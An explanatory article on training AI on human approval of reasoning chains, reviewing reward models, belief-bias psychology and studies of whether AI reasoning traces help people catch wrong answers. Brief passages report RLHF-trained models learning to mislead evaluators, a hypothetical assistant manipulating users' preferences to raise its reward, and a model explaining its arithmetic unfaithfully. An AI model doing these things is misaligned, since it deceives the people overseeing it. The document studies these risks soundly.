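# When People Endorse Reasoning That Is Wrong: Human Approval as a Training Target for AI

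## What is endorsement of a reasoning chain, and why train on it?

A reasoning chain is the series of written steps that leads from a question to an answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write such chains when they work through problems in mathematics, programming, medicine or law, a practice researchers usually call chain of thought. Endorsement is a reader's judgement that a chain, one of its steps or its answer is right. Developers collect these judgements and train models to produce reasoning and answers that people endorse, partly because many tasks have no better training signal. But people approve some reasoning that is wrong and reject some that is right, and training on their approval can teach the model both mistakes.

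### A chain with one bad step

An example comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI. Alice and Bob each have a bag holding five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice moves a random ball from her bag into Bob's. Bob then moves a random ball from his bag into Alice's. What is the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents? A version of GPT-4 wrote an answer that runs, in paraphrase:

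1. Alice can pick any of 5 balls and Bob any of the 6 then in his bag, so the process can go 5 × 6 = 30 ways.
2. The bags match at the end only if Alice and Bob exchanged the same colour.
3. There are five colours, so there are five ways to exchange the same colour.
4. The probability is 5/30, or 1/6.

Step 3 is wrong. Suppose Alice moves her red ball. Bob's bag now holds six balls, two of them red, and returning either red ball makes the bags match. Each of the five colours therefore gives two ways to match, so there are ten in all and the probability is 10/30, or 1/3. The mistake is easy to miss because there are five colours, so "five ways" sounds right. Step 1 counted individual balls but step 3 counted colours, so the division in step 4 mixes the two.

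The model that wrote this chain reached the right answer in only 18.5% of its attempts at the problem. A second model, trained to recognise errors using people's marks on individual steps, missed the mistake. It also accepted a chain that lists fourteen terms of a sequence, followed by the claim that the sequence repeats every twelve terms, even though the eleventh term already equals the first.

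### Truth, validity, faithfulness and approval

Correctness can mean that the answer is true or that each step follows, and a chain can have one without the other. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) describe a model working out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model gave the right answer, 12, but its steps included the statements that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

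To see how common this is, the researchers asked annotators to check chains that ended in the right answer. Of these chains, 19.8% contained a wrong step when the model was trained only on whether its final answers were right, compared with 11.4% when it was trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). The rates of wrong steps are rough, since the 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators must flag the error and 31.7% if one is enough.

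A written chain is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer, which is a separate matter from whether the steps are valid or the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table containing entries such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The sum is right and the carrying method is valid, but the explanation leaves out part of what the model did.

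A chain can also be faithful but unsound, since a model might make a counting error internally and write that same error down. Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among their conditions for a faithful chain but concede that it is not a strict one, because a model can itself reason badly. It seems cleaner to measure faithfulness and validity separately, as Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI Reasoning*. The limited data available also support separating them. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) compared measures of unfaithfulness with answer correctness and found no consistently clear association across datasets and models.

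Unlike all of these, approval is a fact about the reader. Whether someone accepts the ball chain depends on who reads it and for how long, but the probability is 1/3 regardless. A reader who has only the text cannot tell whether the chain is faithful, so endorsement can at best track whether the answer is true and the steps hold.

### Counting the two kinds of mistake

A reader can approve or reject a reasoning chain, and the chain can be right or wrong, so there are four possible results. In the invented numbers below, a reader has judged 200 chains, of which 120 are right and 80 wrong.

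| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain is right | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Chain is wrong | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong chains that the reader accepts, here 32 of 80, or 40%. These 32 are convincing errors, meaning wrong chains that readers tend to accept. Precision is the share of accepted chains that are correct, here 96 of 128, or 75%.

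Neither number separates a sharp reader from a strict one. Someone who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero and has told nobody anything. Discrimination corrects for this by comparing how often the reader accepts right chains with how often the same reader accepts wrong ones. In the table those rates are 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 percentage points. A reader who accepts everything scores zero on this measure, as does one who rejects everything or tosses a coin. (Psychologists often put the same comparison on another scale, called d′, on which this reader scores about 1.1.)

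Precision depends on how often the model is right as well as on the reader's skill, so a reader who was good enough for one set of problems may not be good enough for a harder set. Suppose the same person reads chains for 200 harder problems, and the model is right on only 20 of them. If the reader accepts right and wrong chains at the same rates as before, they accept 16 right chains and 72 wrong ones, and precision falls from 75% to 18%.

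The overall approval rate is also a poor guide. The reader in the table got 56 of the 200 verdicts wrong, yet accepted 64% of the chains when 60% were in fact right. The two rates are close because the 32 false acceptances and the 24 false rejections nearly cancel out. Every count in the table also depends on whether the scorer uses "right" to describe the answer or the steps. The face-mask chain reaches a right answer through faulty steps, so accepting it is a mistake only if the steps count.

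The 24 false rejections get less attention than convincing errors, but they matter for training. If readers reject a sound argument because it is unfamiliar or hard to follow, training makes the model less likely to produce arguments like it. Some of these rejections are deliberate. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step as bad if its computations were not easy to verify, even if it was correct. This may be a reasonable way to get chains that people can check, but it also discourages some correct reasoning. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where one can improve a layout by measuring power consumption and area, while approving each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

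### From verdicts to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on human judgements. People cannot read every output, so developers collect a limited set of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its predictions serve as the reward.

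The usual recipe, as set out by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from comparisons. A person sees two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each a score, *r*, and the scores imply a probability that a person would prefer A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each chain a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring chain about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula doesn't include correctness. If readers preferred the fluent ball chain ending in 1/6 to a clumsy one ending in 1/3, the reward model would learn to score the fluent one higher, as its training objective requires.

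Reasoning tasks also involve a choice of what to judge. Outcome supervision labels only the final result, and these labels train an outcome reward model. Process supervision labels each step, and these labels train a process reward model. In the ball chain, an outcome label marks 1/6 as wrong, while process labels mark steps 1 and 2 as right and step 3 as wrong. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole chain, so a chain of ten steps at 95% each scores about 60%.

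Step labels can come from people, automated methods or a mix of the two, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that has a model finish the problem many times from a given step, then labels the step by how often those attempts reach the correct answer, which must already be known.

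*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder for people to spot. The paper distinguishes three rewards that are easily confused. The oracle reward is true correctness, which is what the developer wants. The human reward is a real person's judgment, typically made alone and with little time. The proxy reward is a learned or otherwise automatic substitute for that judgment, and it is the only one of the three used to train the model.

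People in a hurry overlook subtle mistakes and approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model that predicts their verdicts well will reproduce these errors and add some of its own. For their programming task, Wen and colleagues built a simple proxy that imitated how their evaluators checked code, by running a couple of easy tests. The proxy correlated with the human verdict at 0.59, while true correctness correlated with it at only 0.49.

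The oracle reward is often also based on human judgement, but made under better conditions. In the study's reading-comprehension task, the "true" answer was the one that three to five people had settled on with no time limit. The gap between the oracle and human rewards is therefore partly due to time pressure, so there is some hope that better working conditions could narrow it.

### The case for training on endorsement

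Developers still use endorsement mostly because the alternative, a verifiable reward computed by an automatic check, is unavailable for many tasks. Verifiable rewards work very well where a program can compare an answer with a key or run code against tests, and Yang and colleagues credit them with much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. They add that no such check exists for many tasks that matter in practice, including open-ended questions, creative writing and long sequences of actions by AI agents, where several results may be acceptable. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe the same problem and recommend using rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria for judging an output. Rubrics make the judgement more orderly, but somebody still has to decide what goes into them and whether an output meets them.

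Judging steps also gives more information than judging results. Most of a model's attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another attempt failed adds little information. A step label shows where the first error is and that the steps before it were sound. Lightman and colleagues think this explains why their process reward model did better. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam and competition questions in mathematics and science, and kept the solution that the reward model scored highest (best-of-n). The process reward model's pick was right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

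Another argument for training on endorsement is safety. Lightman and colleagues counted it as an advantage that process supervision "more directly rewards models for following a human-endorsed chain-of-thought". A model rewarded only for results may get them in ways its developers would not accept. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction over time. Such an assistant could increase its reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action as it comes, and later changes in their tastes do not alter that rating, the assistant gets no extra reward for nudging them.

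The evidence covers less than the argument claims. Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their labellers could also see the correct final answer to each problem, which is not available for the tasks where endorsement is supposed to be needed. Mathematics is also not a typical subject. Uesato and colleagues note that bad steps in mathematics usually lead to a wrong answer, whereas in other fields bad behaviour such as manipulation can raise the ratings. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work by Lightman and colleagues, says that nobody knows how far the results extend beyond mathematics.

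The announcement also seems to treat human-endorsed reasoning and aligned reasoning as the same thing. It says that process supervision trains a model to produce a chain of thought "endorsed by humans", and later that it rewards "an aligned chain-of-thought". The two are close to the same if most of what careful people endorse is correct. In the table's terms, precision has to be high, and it has to stay high on the chains a model writes after it has been trained to win approval. That has to be tested, and the result may well differ between a ball-counting puzzle and a medical diagnosis.

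## Why do people accept arguments that do not hold?

People often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and they usually study it with syllogisms, which are arguments in which two premises link three categories. A syllogism's validity doesn't depend on facts about the real world, so an experimenter can vary validity and believability separately and count how often people accept invalid arguments and reject valid ones.

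### Four syllogisms about cigarettes

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, mostly gave students short passages on current affairs that contained two premises, then asked whether a conclusion followed. The students had to treat everything in the passage as true and say yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed. The table shows one argument of each kind, in slightly simpler words, and the share of students who accepted that kind in each of the three experiments.

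| Kind | Example | First (24 students) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
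| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The flaw in the invalid argument for the believable conclusion takes a moment to see. If cheap cigarettes existed but expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would be true. The conclusion would be false, because every addictive thing would be a cigarette. In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted an argument of this kind, the same number as accepted a valid argument for a believable conclusion.

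The students paid some attention to logic, since they accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. They also seem to have understood the task. The instructions in the third experiment stressed logical necessity twice, and students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

Many of the students explained their decisions or thought aloud. Those who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion tended to mention the premises, while those who rejected it more often brought up irrelevant information. The third experiment counts against dividing the students into logical and illogical ones. Each student in that experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. A student's verdict on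 one argument barely predicted their verdict on the other, so a single test question would not have identified good judges.

### Poorer reasoning or a readier yes?

At face value, people reason worse about conclusions they believe. In the third experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 24 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 47 when it was not. Evans and colleagues suggested that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree, an idea now known as selective scrutiny. They also suggested that people misunderstand logical necessity. The premises of these invalid arguments do not contradict the conclusion, and people may think that is enough when the conclusion is believable.

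In 2010 Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that there was no difference in reasoning to explain, because belief only makes people readier to say yes. Their analysis uses signal detection theory. Each argument strikes the reader as more or less strong. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reader answers "valid" whenever the strength passes some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, while the general leaning towards yes or no depends on where the reader puts the threshold. If both ranges are bell curves of equal width, discrimination is

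$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of valid arguments the reader accepts, *F* is the false positive rate, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1).

Gaps in percentage points can mislead because a lower threshold pushes both acceptance rates towards 100%, where they have less room to differ. *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives figures from one of the 2010 experiments. People accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68% and 32% when it was not. The gaps are 25 and 36 points, but the d′ values are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.94. If a reader with a d′ of 0.94 lowered their threshold until they accepted 61% of invalid arguments, they would accept about 89% of valid ones. The gap would shrink to 28 points even though they reasoned as well as before. The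 lower threshold therefore explains most of the apparent loss of reasoning ability when conclusions are believable.

Another of the 2010 experiments moved the threshold using abstract problems, which had no believable content. Two groups got the same problems, half of them valid, but the researchers told one group that 85% of the arguments were valid and the other that 15% were. The first group accepted 79% of the valid arguments and 67% of the invalid ones. The second accepted 55% and 31%, so its false positive rate was less than half the first group's.

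A change of scale does not account for the 1983 results, however. The same formula applied to the third of those experiments gives a d′ of about 0.9 for believable conclusions and 1.6 for unbelievable ones. These figures are rough because each student judged only one or two arguments of each kind. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) used far more data, with individual judgements and confidence ratings from 993 people in 22 studies. Discrimination, measured with a statistic closely related to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. At those levels, someone asked to pick the valid argument from one valid and one invalid argument will be right about 67% or 68% of the time.

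That average may hide differences between people and problems. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability did affect accuracy for complex syllogisms, but not for simple ones. According to Rotello and Heit, the effect also depended on higher cognitive ability and unlimited time to decide. Perhaps selective scrutiny is real but takes ability and effort, so it appears only in people who can find the flaw when they look.

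Believable conclusions might also make every argument for them seem stronger, valid or not, without moving the threshold. The two accounts are hard to tell apart when the same person sees both kinds of conclusion, so Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gave one group of 40 students only believable conclusions and another group of 39 only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief only made arguments seem stronger, each group would adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and the groups would not differ. Instead, the believable group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, while the other group accepted 75% and 34%. This favours a shift in threshold, but only if people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they see. If they used the same threshold whatever arguments they saw, both accounts would predict the same results.

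The best way to correct these judgements depends on their cause. If people reason worse about believable conclusions, their verdicts lack information that no statistical adjustment can restore, and they would need more time, training or help with checking. If people only lower their threshold for accepting arguments with believable conclusions, the information is still there and the remedies can be simple. One could tell readers the true odds that an argument is valid, penalise them for accepting invalid ones, or ask them to compare two arguments for the same conclusion, so that its believability favours neither.

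For the average reader, the evidence seems to favour the easy remedies, but their effect is limited. A reader with a perfectly placed threshold would still pick the invalid argument from a pair about one time in three. When two chains of reasoning reach different answers, the more plausible answer still has an advantage when the two are compared.

Relying on belief is also not always a mistake. What readers already know is evidence about whether an answer is true, and they would be foolish to ignore it, but it distracts them when they are judging whether an argument's steps hold.

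### Opinions, explanations and easy reading

People tend to find evidence more convincing when it supports a belief they care about, which psychologists call biased assimilation. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had 48 students, half supporters and half opponents of capital punishment, read about two invented studies. One suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other suggested that it does not. Students found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, and found faults in the other. The researchers swapped the methods and results between students, and the same method seemed sound to students whose view it supported and flawed to those whose view it contradicted.

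After reading the mixed evidence, students on both sides reported that their views had become more extreme, but this finding relies on their own accounts of the change. The double standard is better supported, although we cannot use it to determine which students judged a given study correctly, because there was no agreed right answer. Checking surprising results more closely is reasonable, but people who do this only for unwelcome results will miss errors in the welcome ones.

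People can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. The ratings fell after participants had to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker, or absent, for things like film plots and procedures such as baking a cake, so general boastfulness does not fully explain it. The illusion seems to arise when people can picture the parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts produce the effect.

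The experiment measured what people thought of their own knowledge and did not ask them to judge false explanations. Still, it suggests why an argument with a missing step can satisfy readers who feel able to supply that step. It also suggests a test in which readers reconstruct a step before they approve it.

Irrelevant information can make an explanation more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues described psychological findings to people and followed each with either a good explanation or a bad one that only restated the finding. Some versions also included a remark about the brain that had no bearing on the logic. People without neuroscience training and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the remark, and the effect was largest for bad explanations. The remark did not make the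 explanations more satisfying to experts.

Later experiments confirmed the main effect but qualified it. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of good and circular explanations alike. It seems to have made the students more willing to approve explanations in general, rather than less able to tell good ones from bad. Adding brain images to the text did not raise the ratings further. Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor (2016) found a similar preference in other sciences. People rated explanations higher when they mentioned a more fundamental science, whether or not it was relevant. So the appeal may come less from neuroscience in particular than from the impression that the explanation reaches a deeper level.

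How easily people can process a statement, which psychologists call fluency, also affects whether they accept it. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge a statement true when it was easy to read. These were single factual claims that most people would have had to guess about, so the effect may be weaker for an argument that a reader can check.

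Text that is harder to read does not necessarily make people more careful. Adam Alter and colleagues (2007) reported that students did better on trick questions printed in a hard-to-read font, but Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues (2015) found no benefit when they pooled that experiment with many attempts to repeat it.

### Are people better judges of other people's arguments?

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) takes a more hopeful view of how people evaluate arguments. Under its argumentative theory, reasoning works best in discussion, where it serves to persuade others and to assess their arguments. Someone who opens with a weak argument saves effort, because the other person will point out what is wrong with it. A listener who accepted weak arguments, however, would be easy to mislead. The theory therefore predicts that people put little effort into their own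 arguments but evaluate other people's critically.

Testing this is hard because other people's arguments also differ in quality. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by tricking people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They recruited 237 people online, gave them five syllogisms with five possible answers each, and asked for a reason with every answer. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer alongside an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

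On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's. They told participants who had answered wrongly that they had given the right answer, and told those who had answered correctly that they had given the most common wrong answer.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed a switch. Among the others, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers.

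People might have done better only because they were seeing the problem again. A second experiment, with 174 people, tested this by asking for a quick, intuitive answer first and a reason afterwards. Writing a reason hardly helped. On the problem the researchers would later switch, participants changed 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they were then shown their own argument as if it were someone else's, those who missed the switch rejected 69% of their arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

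People were therefore more likely to reject their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them, especially when the arguments were bad. This is good evidence that people judge their own arguments leniently, but much weaker evidence that they judge other people's arguments well. They still accepted about a third of the arguments for wrong answers and rejected over 40% of those for right answers. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, about the same modest level as in the 22 studies of syllogisms.

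The design also gave participants help that ordinary readers cannot count on. Participants who saw their own bad argument had just read that they had given a different answer, which was the correct one. They could reject the argument by sticking to the answer on the screen. Every participant faced an argument against "their" answer, so the experiment does not separate the effect of hearing an argument from someone else from the effect of disagreeing with it. Readers who have no answer of their own, or who agree with the conclusion, may be far less critical. Trouche and colleagues expect such readers to be lax, and cite the 1983 belief bias experiments to support the claim that people are worse at telling good arguments from bad when they agree with the conclusion. The later meta-analysis does not support that claim for the average person.

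The main results also come disproportionately from weaker reasoners, because the researchers excluded people who said they had noticed the switch. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered correctly said they noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a commentary in Discover, adds that some of the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. But many who said they had noticed the switch could not identify the altered problem, so the researchers probably also excluded some people who had been fooled.

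### Does expertise solve the problem?

Mathematicians should be good at rejecting flawed arguments, since checking arguments is part of their job and mathematics has unusually strict standards. Less experienced readers of proofs do badly. Weber (2008) describes earlier work in which only six of thirteen undergraduate mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, and only two of the six had a legitimate mathematical reason. In another study, many of the 16 well-qualified school teachers were willing to accept flawed arguments as proofs. Trainee primary teachers often judged arguments by their form instead of their content.

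Experts read proofs differently from novices. Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short proofs. Students spent a larger share of their time on the formulas. Mathematicians looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines, which suggests that they were working out why one line was supposed to follow from the last. The mathematicians still sometimes disagreed about whether these short proofs were valid.

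In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one supposed proof in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof. Mathematicians who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it an objection raised by other mathematicians, and most kept their original verdict.

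Some of the acceptances may not be errors. One mathematician can see a gap and think it harmless or trivial to fill, while another thinks that an argument with the same gap is not a proof. The difference between pure and applied mathematicians suggests that their standards differ. The response to the objection fits this too, since people who had merely overlooked the gap should have changed their minds on seeing it. Either way, someone collecting labels has much the same problem, because the label depends on whom they ask.

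*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found more agreement in a survey of 94 mathematicians about five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. The mathematicians disagreed over a visual argument and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded these as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. The two surveys are compatible if experts agree on clear cases and divide on doubtful ones. But agreement on good proofs is little evidence of the false positive rate. Measuring that would require giving the same people subtly broken proofs in a standard style.

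Mathematicians also do not check everything they accept. In *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians and described three approaches to published proofs: going through a proof line by line, looking at how its larger parts fit together, and trusting that other mathematicians have already read it. Such trust is a sensible way to get through a large literature, but it means that an expert's acceptance sometimes repeats a colleague's judgement without adding an independent check.

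An author's name can also make an argument more persuasive. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos showed students and research mathematicians the same argument with and without an expert mathematician's name. In some situations, both groups found it more persuasive with the name. This seems to conflict with an experiment that Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe, in which people rated equally strong arguments much the same whether they came from a trusted or a distrusted source. Mercier and Sperber expect a speaker's status to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude after a given amount of effort. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos propose that authority matters only when the reader is already unsure whether the argument works. If so, the two results are compatible, because a name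 would have little influence on readers who can check a proof completely and more on those who can't.

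## Does reading an AI's reasoning help people spot wrong answers?

Showing people an AI's reasoning makes them accept more of its right answers and usually more of its wrong ones too. There is only limited evidence that it makes them better at telling the two apart.

Before chatbots were common, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Much of the research from that period used explanations such as highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the AI's output. Language models instead write fluent prose, and can do so in support of almost any answer.

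When people accept more answers after reading an AI's reasoning, they could be better at telling right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any answer. Not every study reports the separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers needed to distinguish these explanations.

### Five ways to present an exam answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested readers who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of them correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right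 and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The researchers put 25 people in each of five groups, which saw:

- only the answer
- the answer and the full trace, meaning the raw text R1 produced while working on the problem
- the answer and a summary of that trace
- the answer and an argument that it was right, which another model wrote afterwards
- the answer and arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards.

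The paper reports each group's accuracy, *A*, and the share of right answers it accepted, *H*. Half the answers were wrong, so accuracy is the average of *H* and the share of wrong answers rejected. The false positive rate, *F*, follows from this:

$$F = 1 + H - 2A$$

For the full trace, that is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604, or about 55%.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Accuracy |
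|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76.0% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 64.6% | 52% | 12 | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 75.0% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

Another table in the paper directly reports how often people accepted wrong answers, and its figures differ from these by about a point. In that table, people accepted wrong answers 54.2% of the time with the answer alone and 54.0% with the trace, so the trace did not increase acceptance.

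Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" is too strong for traces. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who also read a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and at most two points more of the wrong ones. They were exactly as accurate as people who read arguments for and against the answer. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was about 0.2 with the answer alone, 0.6 with the trace and 0.5 with arguments for and against. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations better, since people who read them accepted the most wrong answers, but even these explanations increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones.

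The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which it defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But by its own figures, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% with one-sided explanations, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with explanations that argued both sides.

The two-sided explanation and the trace seem to prevent different mistakes. Readers of the two-sided explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than readers of the trace, but they rejected more of the right ones (32% compared with 24%). The two-sided explanation is the better choice if the main worry is accepting convincing errors, but there is little reason to prefer either if rejecting right answers also matters.

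All of these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The drop from 53% to 47% in the acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance, as could the rise in accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4%. The main text gives no significance tests. The best-supported result is the 15-point rise in the acceptance of right answers among people who read the trace, which would be fairly unusual by chance.

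The results also varied with whether participants said they could solve the problem. Among those who said they could not, accuracy was highest with the trace, at 58.9%, compared with 56.7% with arguments both ways and 46.7% with the answer alone. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the order reversed, with 80.0% for the answer alone and 63.6% for the trace. These subgroups are even smaller, but plausibly the reasoning helped people who could not solve the problem and distracted those who could check the answer themselves.

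How helpful a trace felt was a poor guide to its value. When people rated a trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and were right 66.7% of the time. A trace may be confusing because the model had difficulty with the question, in which case the reader's dissatisfaction is useful information.

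A larger experiment gives less reason to think that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Before answering each question, they saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The responses contained an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

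| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown an answer without reasoning, people agreed more often if it was wrong, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions was usually more plausible than the right one.

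Without links, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, much as in the exam study. With links, the increases were 6.5 points for right answers and nearly 9 for wrong ones. These increases look more like a general readiness to agree than an improved ability to spot errors.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no links and no explanation, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask it. When the wrong answer came with an explanation but still no links, 27.6% did, and participants were more confident in their final answers.

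### Long traces and lower scores

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people work on ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Participants had to consult a chatbot on every problem, and it was right on five of the ten. They could submit any answer they liked, whereas people in the exam study could only accept or reject the answer they were given.

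People who saw only the chatbot's answers got 6.18 problems right on average, and people who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11, which is not a reliable difference. Those who saw the full reasoning trace got 5.46. Seeing the reasoning in either form increased trust, from 3.61 on a five-point scale to 3.83 with the summary and 3.80 with the full trace. All three groups thought they had got about eight problems right.

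Anyone who copied every answer from the chatbot would have scored 5, only slightly below the full-trace group. That group may have copied more than the summary group did. In their written comments, 35.3% described relying on the chatbot for answers with little evaluation of their own, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. But Fernandes and colleagues do not split the scores by whether the chatbot was right, so the full-trace group could also have lost points by rejecting good advice.

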